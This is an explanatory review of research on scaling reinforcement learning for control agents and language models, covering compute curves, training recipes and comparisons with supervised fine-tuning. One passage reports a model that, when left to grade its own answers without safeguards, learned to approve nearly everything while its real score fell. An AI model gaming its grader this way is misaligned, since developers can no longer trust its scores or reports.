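These laws cover tasks that the agents could already learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans et al., 2025) tested whether more data would let value-based methods solve much harder tasks. It studied offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting during training. In three of the four tasks, a robot arm had to move eight cubes or solve one of two button puzzles. In the fourth, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. Scripts generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps, and the largest was 1,000 times the usual size.

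Three standard offline RL methods and one imitation method often stopped improving far below 100% success. None solved all the tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. They generally improved well with more data on tasks with only two cubes or a smaller puzzle, which suggests that the scripts had produced suitable data.

Park and colleagues then tried to improve SAC+BC, which had performed best of these methods on the shorter tasks. SAC+BC combines value learning with imitation of the recorded actions. They enlarged its network 35-fold to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, larger batches, lower learning rates and five times as many updates, among other changes. Some of these helped on the maze, but none substantially improved performance across all the tasks.

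They suspected that errors were building up over long chains of estimates, so they built a simpler test to isolate this effect. A lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, and each state has one correct action out of two. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The dataset covers every state and action, so unlike a learner facing the lock with 20 levers, the agent has no need to explore. They compared ordinary TD learning with a version whose target uses n recorded rewards before it turns to an estimate:

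r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1)r_n + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n)

With n = 64, information from the end of the longest lock reaches the start through 64 estimates instead of 4,096.

As the lock grew longer, ordinary TD learning deteriorated faster than the 64-step version. Both had similar TD errors, but ordinary TD's value estimates were much less accurate, especially in states far from the end. A value function can therefore be inaccurate even when its training error is low. Neither a larger network nor slower updates helped much.

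Longer targets also helped on many of the full tasks, with the network and the rest of the training objective unchanged. Another change was to split the policy into one part that chose an intermediate goal and another that chose the actions to reach it. With eight cubes, methods without this split had little or no success. SHARSA, a new method, combines both changes. It samples several intermediate goals from a policy trained by imitation and picks the one with the highest value according to its value function. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them all even with 1 billion steps.

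The drawback of longer targets is that they include the consequences of whatever actions the agent took in the data. In the two-step example, suppose the recorded action in B was a mistake that earned 0. A two-step target gives A a value of 0, while a one-step target can use the better action in B and give A a value of 1. SHARSA's standard version assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some problems no algorithm can safely shorten the horizon.

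### Goals as labels

Another way to avoid chains of estimates is to take the training targets directly from recorded experience. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* does this with contrastive RL. Given a state and an action, the network learns to identify which of several candidate states came later in the same episode, where the other candidates come from other episodes. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions that the network associates with reaching the goal. Each choice among 512 candidates could provide up to 9 bits of information, compared with at most 1 for a pass/fail reward.

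The experiments deepened the networks from 4 layers to 64, and in some cases to as many as 1,024. The agents explored from scratch and were scored on how many of 1,000 steps they spent near the goal. Deeper networks multiplied the score by 2 to 5 in tasks with robot arms and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. The largest multiples partly reflect low scores from the shallow networks, since a 50-fold gain is possible only if the shallow network scored 20 or less.

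Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. On the basic humanoid task, an agent with 4 layers threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked. In a maze, a 64-layer agent fell down, but a 256-layer one learned to vault the wall. Such jumps make it hard to predict from small networks whether a large one will succeed. In three environments, going from 4 layers to 8 improved performance more than making the 4 layers up to eight times wider. Larger batches helped only the deeper networks, much as Fu and colleagues found with TD learning.

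*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrastive method can destroy structure that long-range planning needs, because it pushes the internal representations of different states apart even when the states are similar. Its alternative is a network that predicts when the agent will reach the goal. For each future step, the network estimates the chance that the agent reaches the goal at that step, given that it has not done so earlier. If the chances are 20% at the first step and 50% at the second, the chance that the agent has still not arrived after two steps is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Episodes that end before the agent reaches the goal are also useful, because they show that reaching it takes longer than the recorded time.

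A humanoid agent trained to predict only its first arrival at the goal learned to lunge at it and fall over. With 32 layers, the agent reached the goal in every trial but spent almost no time there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues therefore changed the predicted event to staying at the goal for several steps in a row. When they required 32 steps, the humanoid spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal. In 7 of 12 environments, their 32-layer agents did substantially better than contrastive agents with up to 64 layers.

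They also made the longest maze four times larger and trained both methods on 1 billion steps. The contrastive agent succeeded less than 30% of the time and the new agent more than 80%. The choice of training objective therefore makes a large difference on long tasks, even without chains of estimates.

### Weak algorithms and hard problems

Much of the earlier difficulty in scaling learned value functions came from particular algorithms. Park and colleagues improved results on the same tasks and data by computing targets over more recorded steps, while making the network 35 times larger helped much less. The contrastive and survival methods still learn by trial and error, but they could use far deeper networks than earlier agents. Both approaches made value learning more like supervised learning, because the targets came more from recorded outcomes and less from the network's own estimates.

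Better targets do not solve exploration. The new survival method did poorly on a task in which a robot arm had to push an object, because the arm rarely touched the object. Even a deeper network cannot learn to push from data in which the object does not move. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by providing datasets with wide coverage. Their results therefore show what an algorithm can learn from good data, and an agent that has to collect its own data may do much worse.

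These experiments provide little evidence about how GRPO scales on language models, because GRPO does not learn a value function. They are more relevant to a developer who wants to add one to reuse old answers or give credit to individual steps. With one-step targets at every token of a 12,000-token answer, the final reward would have to pass through 12,000 estimates, about three times as many as in the longest lock. Treating every 200 tokens as one action would reduce that to 60, but the developer could no longer use the value function to identify which token within a segment had mattered.

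Poor targets may also do less damage to language models than to small control networks. Language models have far more parameters and can already distinguish many situations after pretraining, so changing one estimate might disturb others less. But the control agents learned from scratch, and the largest networks behind Fu and colleagues' laws had about 200 million parameters. A developer therefore cannot use the exponents in those laws to decide how large a language model to train or how often to reuse each answer.

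## Scaling experiments with language models

Scaling experiments on language models require far more computation than those on games or simulated robots. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest, and which training choices still matter at a large scale.

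Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each update used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. They set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the average pass rate on them every 100 updates. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to train the model.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the pass rate:

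R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on RL, R is the resulting pass rate, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Suppose that R₀ is 0.25, A is 0.61 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
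|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With B = 1, the score at the midpoint is 0.43, halfway between 0.25 and 0.61. It rises to about 0.58 with ten times as much computation and to about 0.61 with a hundred times as much, after which any further training would add less than half a percentage point. With a higher B, the score rises by the same amount over a narrower range of budgets.

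The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early scores often depart from the curve. The second half followed the prediction closely. The sigmoid's ceiling was 0.645 and stayed the same when the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 1.0, which dropped to 0.74 with the later start.

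The test was easier than it sounds because little improvement was left to predict. With C_mid at 10,909 GPU-hours and B at 1.70, the fitted formula puts the model at 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The second half could therefore raise performance by at most 3 percentage points. The result shows that performance neither collapsed nor rose sharply, but a curve that kept rising slowly might also have passed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably until a run is long enough to reach it.

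A good fit is also weak evidence for this formula. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how agents' scores rise as they work in an environment, reports that several S-shaped curves fit almost equally well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the curve from a shift among strategies the model already has, and reports that the curve's predictions were more reliable for some training mixtures and test subjects than for others.

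### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The table gives their fits for the standard recipe and three larger versions of it.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint in GPU-hours | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
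| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers both raised the performance ceiling, but training runs that used them needed more than four times as much computation to make half of their total gain.

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. It exceeded the smaller model's result with one-sixth of the RL computation. That comparison leaves out pretraining, which presumably took much more computation for Scout, so it does not show that the larger model used less computation overall.

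Two other choices seemed to move the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues tested them separately. One was the loss function. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen too far above what it was when the model wrote the answer. With the limit they used, a token that had a 1% chance is no longer reinforced past 1.26%, which holds back the rare choices that RL needs to reinforce. CISPO still uses such tokens for training but caps the weight of each one, and its ceiling was much higher.

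The other choice was numerical precision. The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same parameters. Training compares these probabilities, so the mismatch adds errors. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Both effects almost disappeared in the final recipe, ScaleRL, which combines the best choices. Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed the climb, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore shows how much a numerical fault can lower the ceiling of a fragile recipe, not how much higher precision helps in general, although the 32-bit layer did help again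 on Scout.

Most of the remaining choices affected speed much more than they affected the ceiling. These include how to average the loss over tokens, how to scale the rewards, whether to penalise long answers, and whether to drop problems the model already passes at least 90% of the time.

The ceiling is hypothetical for unstable recipes, because training may break down before reaching it. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

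The ceiling also depends on what happens before and after RL. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits the same kind of curve and treats the ceiling as a function of how much supervised fine-tuning came first. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, merged the weight changes from two checkpoints of a finished run, which took less than a minute. The merged 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 50.83% for the best of the 19 checkpoints they had measured. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, the difference is only four correct answers. But the merged model's average over nine mathematics benchmarks was also about 2 points higher than that of the stronger of the two checkpoints, so the best score measured during a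 run is not necessarily the best its updates can produce.

### Writing answers while training

GPUs sit idle part of the time if those training the model wait for answers and those generating answers wait for the updated model. Asynchronous training lets both groups work simultaneously, but the policy has changed by the time the trainer uses an answer. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that one batch can mix answers from several earlier versions of the policy, so the training becomes partly off-policy.

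Trainers can correct for this by weighting the data. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 10% and the new one gives it 20%, the token gets a weight of 2. Correcting for a whole answer means multiplying the weights of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000, and that answer would dominate the batch. Practical methods therefore often weight each token separately and limit the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves part of the error.

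Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of organising generation and training. In the usual one, the generators write enough answers for eight updates, and the trainer then works through them, so the later updates use increasingly outdated answers. In PipelineRL, the generators receive each new version of the policy immediately and use it even to finish half-written answers. The trainer pauses if it gets too many versions ahead. Performance improved faster with PipelineRL, and limits of four and eight versions worked equally well. It is unclear whether PipelineRL also raised the ceiling, because the main text reports similar ceilings for both methods, while an appendix lists the choice between them among the few that change the ceiling.

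An answer can become stale while the model is writing it or while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates these two delays and reports that allowing a larger lag slows early learning, so producing more answers per hour does not always make the model improve faster. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes a boundary above which runs collapse. Runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and collapsed in the same batch, so these failures were not random.

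Asynchronous training reduces GPU-hours, the unit Khatri and colleagues use, by cutting idle time. It does not reduce the FLOP needed for each answer, and stale data may increase the number of answers needed.

### Problems, attempts and updates

A developer also has to decide how to divide the answers. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure computation by the total number of attempts:

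attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million attempts allows either 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem. The second plan gives gradient estimates with one-eighth of the noise but updates the model far fewer times.

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours for such comparisons, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With few attempts, the model improved quickly but soon stopped improving. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on problems it initially passed 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and going as high as 2,048 did not help.

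The best number of attempts per problem levelled off sooner on hard problems, which the model passed at most 6% of the time, than on easier ones, even though successes were rarer. Many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved, so it learned nothing from them. Updating more often on the problems it sometimes solved worked better. The aim also matters, because on hard problems more attempts per problem mainly increased the share solved at least once in four tries, while on easy ones they mainly increased the share solved all four times.

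In theory, many small updates are best for a single problem in isolation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result to interference, where learning one problem makes the model worse at another. Even in the easy set, some problems ended with a pass rate near zero. Progress was more even with more attempts per problem.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem. But they reduced the number of problems to keep the batch size constant, and they did not test the hundreds of attempts that worked best in the *IsoCompute Playbook*. The best number of attempts also depends on the size of the problem set. When Cheng and colleagues used only 500 problems, it fell to 256, and 512 led to overfitting. A developer can therefore reuse the general rule but has to find the numbers for each model and dataset.

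### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a different team from the Tan and colleagues who measured memorisation in adapters, studied how the size of the model affects RL. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the failure rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. For a model with N parameters, L fell with computation as

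L ∝ 1/C^k, with k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where K is the largest exponent that any model could reach and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. For the base models, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, which imply the following returns.

| Parameters | Exponent k | Fall in failures from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
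| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |

The reduction under the formula never exceeds about 30%, however large the model. The formula, fitted without data from the 72-billion-parameter model, closely predicted how fast that model would learn. On small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the larger one because it could make more updates with the same computation. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, with smaller exponents. Tan and colleagues counted only the FLOP for training on the answers, not for generating them, but this should change all the budgets by a similar factor and so hardly affect the exponents.

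If this power law held indefinitely, failures would eventually fall to zero. Khatri and colleagues had the same problem with their power law, which predicted a pass rate of 100%. The two studies conflict less than their formulas suggest, because Tan and colleagues' data cover the phase of rapid improvement, the middle of an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight on logarithmic axes. In an appendix, they fit an S-shaped law to the same data and show that its slope approaches zero at both ends.

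To test whether RL needs a constant supply of new problems, the researchers also varied the number of distinct problems while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Training on a small set 25 times worked about as well as training on a larger set fewer times, but training on a small set 100 times led to overfitting. Repetition is probably less harmful than it would be in training on fixed solutions, because the model writes new attempts every time. Reusing problems is useful to developers because problems with reliable automatic checks are scarce.

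The improvement was mostly limited to mathematics. Scores rose on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions, but barely changed on programming and science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Does a flattening curve mean poor scaling?

It is tempting to take the sigmoid as evidence that RL scales badly, since the pretraining laws are usually drawn as straight lines. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of score. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the curve of any method that keeps improving will eventually flatten. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, the sigmoid is equivalent to

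R / (1 − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is the odds of success, which grow as a power law without leveling off. With B = 1, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the pass rate from 50% to 91% and then to 99%. Each of these steps would add 400 points on the Elo scale, which has no upper limit, even though the gains in pass rate shrink.

This objection does not explain the ceilings of 0.61 and 0.71. Those curves flatten well below 100%, so something about the model, the problems or the method must be limiting them. Some problems may have wrong answer keys, and the model may be so unlikely to solve others that it never gets a reward to learn from. It might solve those with far more computation, but a run that ended before then would appear to have reached its ceiling.

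Pretraining also has this kind of limit. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters cannot get its loss below about 1.86, however much text it is trained on. Developers get past that limit by increasing the size of the model and the amount of data together. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problem set fixed in most of their runs, and the ceiling rose when they used a larger model.

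Far above the midpoint, the sigmoid also turns into a power law:

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) · (C_mid/C)^B

With B = 1.70, ten times the computation divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 50. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times the text divides the data penalty by only 1.9. Pass rates and losses are different quantities, so this does not show that RL is faster. But it suggests that RL was limited in these runs by a low ceiling rather than by slow progress towards it.

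These experiments may also make RL look better than it is. Khatri and colleagues took their validation and training problems from the same collection, as did Tan and colleagues for their main results. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score was still rising. Pretraining researchers also test on text similar to the training text, but that text covers nearly everything people write about. A curve for one set of mathematics problems is a much weaker measure of a model's general ability.

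### Pretraining and RL on the same budget

A fair comparison would start with checkpoints from one pretraining run and give several copies of each the same amount of additional computation. One copy would continue pretraining, another would get RL, and others would divide the budget between the two. One more copy would get supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the RL problems, to separate the effect of RL from that of practising those problems. The budget would have to include the computation used to generate answers, and researchers would report it in both FLOP and GPU-hours. They would need to tune each method separately, repeat the runs, and cover several orders of magnitude of computation. The tests should include problems unlike those used for RL and be hard enough that no model scores close to 100%.

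Shen and colleagues came closest to this, using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. For four model sizes, they started RL from 8 to 11 different pretraining checkpoints and looked for the best result at each total FLOP budget.

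When the models had one attempt at each puzzle, small budgets worked best with nearly all the computation going to pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share for RL increased, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL helped the larger ones very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation.

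Pretraining and RL also reinforced each other. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better result after RL, and each doubling of the pretraining data steepened the gains from RL by about the same amount. A 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, also learned faster from RL after longer pretraining.

Chess makes the experiment affordable, but the comparison favours RL in one respect, because the models were trained on puzzles during RL and then tested on puzzles, whereas their pretraining data were ordinary games. Every model got the same amount of supervised fine-tuning, so we do not know whether spending the RL budget on fine-tuning with more worked puzzles would have done as well. The pretraining runs used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the best share for RL was still rising with the budget, so 32% may not be the best share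 for a much larger model.

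## Reinforcement learning and supervised training compared on the same tasks

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues don't show whether more supervised fine-tuning would have helped as much as RL did. Other teams have trained copies of one language model with each method and tested them on the same problems. Supervised training usually gives better results when a stronger model supplies the training answers. But none of these studies gave both methods the same training problems, the same amount of computation and help of the same quality.

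### Imitating a stronger model

The Chinese company DeepSeek used RL to train its large reasoning model R1, then trained much smaller models to imitate solutions written by R1, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained the small Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). It also tried RL directly on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the distilled model averaged 71.55 across the benchmarks and the RL-trained one 58.45. The French company Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, and the distilled version led by only 60.71 to 58.91. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also chose distillation as the standard way to train the smaller ones.

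In both comparisons, the distilled models had more help, because they could copy complete solutions from a much stronger model while the RL-trained models had to find their own. Training the teacher also took a lot of computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, was trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning first. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates. That makes 5.3 million attempts by a very large network, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. R1 itself then went through two more stages of RL, each preceded by supervised fine-tuning.

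Whether distillation saves computation overall depends on how many students share the teacher. Suppose that training the teacher with RL costs T, distilling it into one student costs d, and training one student directly with RL costs r. For n students, distillation is cheaper if

T + n · d < n · r

If T is 100, d is 2 and r is 20, distillation takes more compute for five students and less for six. DeepSeek released at least five distilled models, but it also released the teacher, R1, for people to use, so it could reasonably attribute most of T to R1 itself. A company that wanted only one small model and had no teacher would have to count all of T toward that model.

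These results show that a small model learns more easily from a good teacher than from its own rewards. But the teacher, R1, had learned by RL, so the results do not show that supervised learning could have replaced RL altogether.

### Grading the student's own answers

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a weakness of training a model to copy finished solutions to a mismatch between training and use. The model learns to continue a teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One mistake can take it to a point that no training example covers, where further mistakes become more likely.

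On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the token scores ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. A token at 20% for the student and 40% for the teacher scores +0.7 and becomes more likely. A 12,000-token answer therefore gets 12,000 scores instead of one score for the whole answer.

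The extra scores take extra computation, which we can estimate from the FLOP counts for the three training loops. With a student of 8 billion parameters, RL uses about 64 billion FLOP per token. A teacher of 32 billion parameters uses another 64 billion to read the token, which doubles the total. On-policy distillation therefore uses less computation than RL if it reaches the same score with fewer than half as many tokens. GPU-hours per token should increase by a smaller proportion, because reading tokens is much faster than generating them.

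The teacher also limits what the student can learn. A student that learned perfectly would give every token the same probability as the teacher does, so it would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. RL doesn't have this limit if the student sometimes finds an answer the teacher would have missed and the checking program recognises it.

### Demonstrations against rewards on one set of problems

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* matches the two methods more closely. In it, Cheng and colleagues (not the Cheng and colleagues who wrote the *IsoCompute Playbook*) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned copies of both models on 40,000 worked solutions, which an earlier study had selected from the answers of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives percentage scores on tests of mathematics (AIME and MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench)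 and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

| Model and test | Before | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 48.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma, LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |

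On competition mathematics, supervised training raised Qwen's scores much more than RL did and used far less computation, not counting the teacher's. The RL run generated and trained on about 1.6 million attempts. Supervised training used 60,000 examples, from one and a half passes through the 40,000 solutions. The difference in computation would still be large even if each worked solution was several times longer than an attempt.

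Supervised training did much more damage than RL outside mathematics. Gemma got worse on all 14 non-mathematical tests, and Qwen on 10 of them. Both scored zero on two tests, probably because they no longer answered in the required form, not because they had lost all their knowledge. RL also caused some forgetting. In one test, Qwen had to request a set of facts with a single command to an outside program. The base model did this correctly. After RL on mathematics, the model issued the same command but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the command, so it failed.

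Jiang and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain the difference. The supervised update for a demonstrated answer equals the policy-gradient update with a reward of

1 / π(y | x)

for that answer and 0 for every other. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing the demonstration, the implied reward is a million. Supervised training therefore pulls the model towards the teacher's answers however foreign they are to it. Ordinary RL gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so it mostly reinforces correct answers that the model already writes. This also fits Gemma's larger losses, since its teacher came from the Qwen family, although the two students differed in other ways too.

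### A case where rewards beat imitation

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft-SVeRL* that RL did better than supervised fine-tuning. They used RL to train Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist. A 20-billion-parameter language model, the verifier, then judged every answer against every item, and the reward was the share of items it accepted. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on answers by a 120-billion-parameter model.

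| Test | Before | Imitating the 120B model | RL with the 20B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| MATH500 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 39.3 |

The verifier was a sixth the size of the model that wrote the demonstrations, but RL called it far more often. The run lasted 500 updates with a batch size of 256. If the batch size counts individual answers, the verifier graded 128,000 of them, and since most checklists had five to eight items, it made well over 600,000 judgements, each with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. One demonstration for each of the 56,339 training prompts would have required far fewer calls to the larger model. Dash and colleagues do not match the computation used by the two methods, so RL may have performed better partly because it used more.

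Their other experiments show that RL with a learned verifier also needs a good teacher. In runs of 200 updates, the 20-billion-parameter verifier raised the IFEval score to 82.4%. When the starting model acted as the verifier with the same checklists, the score stayed at 73.8%. When the starting model wrote the checklists and the 20-billion-parameter model judged them, the score reached 75.1%. In a separate method, the model judged its own answers during training, with safeguards against lenient marking, and reached at most 77.0% in 100 updates. Without the safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything, and its real score fell to 55.1% after 400 updates.

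RL's one clear advantage in both this experiment and the one by Cheng and colleagues was that it did less harm to skills outside the training data. That may justify using more computation if a developer needs one model to do many things.

### What RL adds after supervised training

Most developers use supervised fine-tuning first and then RL, so the practical question is often how much RL adds after fine-tuning. Sagtani and Garg (2026) isolated this gain on a small scale in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Each task presents a faulty setup for training an AI model, and the model being tested has to name the fault and correct the settings. A program grades the answers and awards partial credit. Sagtani and Garg trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on difficult tasks of the same kind and on a shifted set with new wording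 and variants.

| Training | Difficult tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Supervised only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Supervised, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

For the types of task where the researchers expected RL to help, the gain after supervised training was 0.22 points out of 100 on the difficult set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted set (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals reflect the choice of test tasks but not the variation between training runs, because the researchers ran each method only once.

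RL had more attempts to learn from than supervised training had examples. It made 7,680 attempts, while supervised training made two passes over 1,200 demonstrations. But the demonstrations were perfect and cost almost nothing, because the program that generated the tasks also produced them. Harder problems rarely come with such demonstrations. The RL run was also very short, at 60 updates, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computation.

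Sagtani and Garg suggest that the gain was tiny because the model kept making the same mistakes, an explanation that could apply more widely. After supervised training, 160 of the 200 difficult tasks still had imperfect scores, and on 95 of those, three separate answers earned exactly the same score. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores, so RL should add more where a model's remaining errors vary from one attempt to the next.

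*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on problems selected with that in mind. The model uses 0.76 billion of its 8.4 billion parameters for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, it received 1,480 RL updates on puzzles, mathematics and programming, then 384 on chat and instructions. The first 232 updates mostly used problems that an earlier model passed well under 75% of the time. The next 400 updates used 400 kinds of generated problem, each starting at a difficulty where the model passed about half of its attempts.

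RL took an estimated share of slightly under 1% of the total computation, even at 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N. The estimate assumes that each of the 1,480 updates used one batch of 128 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 3 million attempts in all. At the reported answer lengths, that is roughly 90 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning used 660 billion tokens, and all the earlier stages together used 13.2 trillion.

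Washbourne and colleagues call the mathematics and programming stage the main one for building capability, but they did not test the stages separately. They measured the effect of RL by comparing the model after supervised fine-tuning with the finished model, which also had the 384 chat and instruction updates. They also did not train a copy of the model with more supervised training instead of RL. Their report is therefore weaker evidence about RL's marginal value than the much smaller study by Sagtani and Garg, though its conditions are closer to those in which companies use RL.

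### Does RL teach anything new?

A higher score after RL could mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves ones it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

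1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has made the model four times as good for a user who asks once, but much worse for one who can check a hundred answers. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models in 2025. RL raised scores when the models had a few attempts, but the base model solved more problems when both had many. The same year, however, Liu and colleagues reported that ProRL, a method for much longer RL runs, widened the range of problems the model could solve, mainly where the base model had done poorly.

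Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from the Qwen base model and from the version trained with RL on mathematics.

| Test | pass@1, base | pass@1, RL | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
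| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
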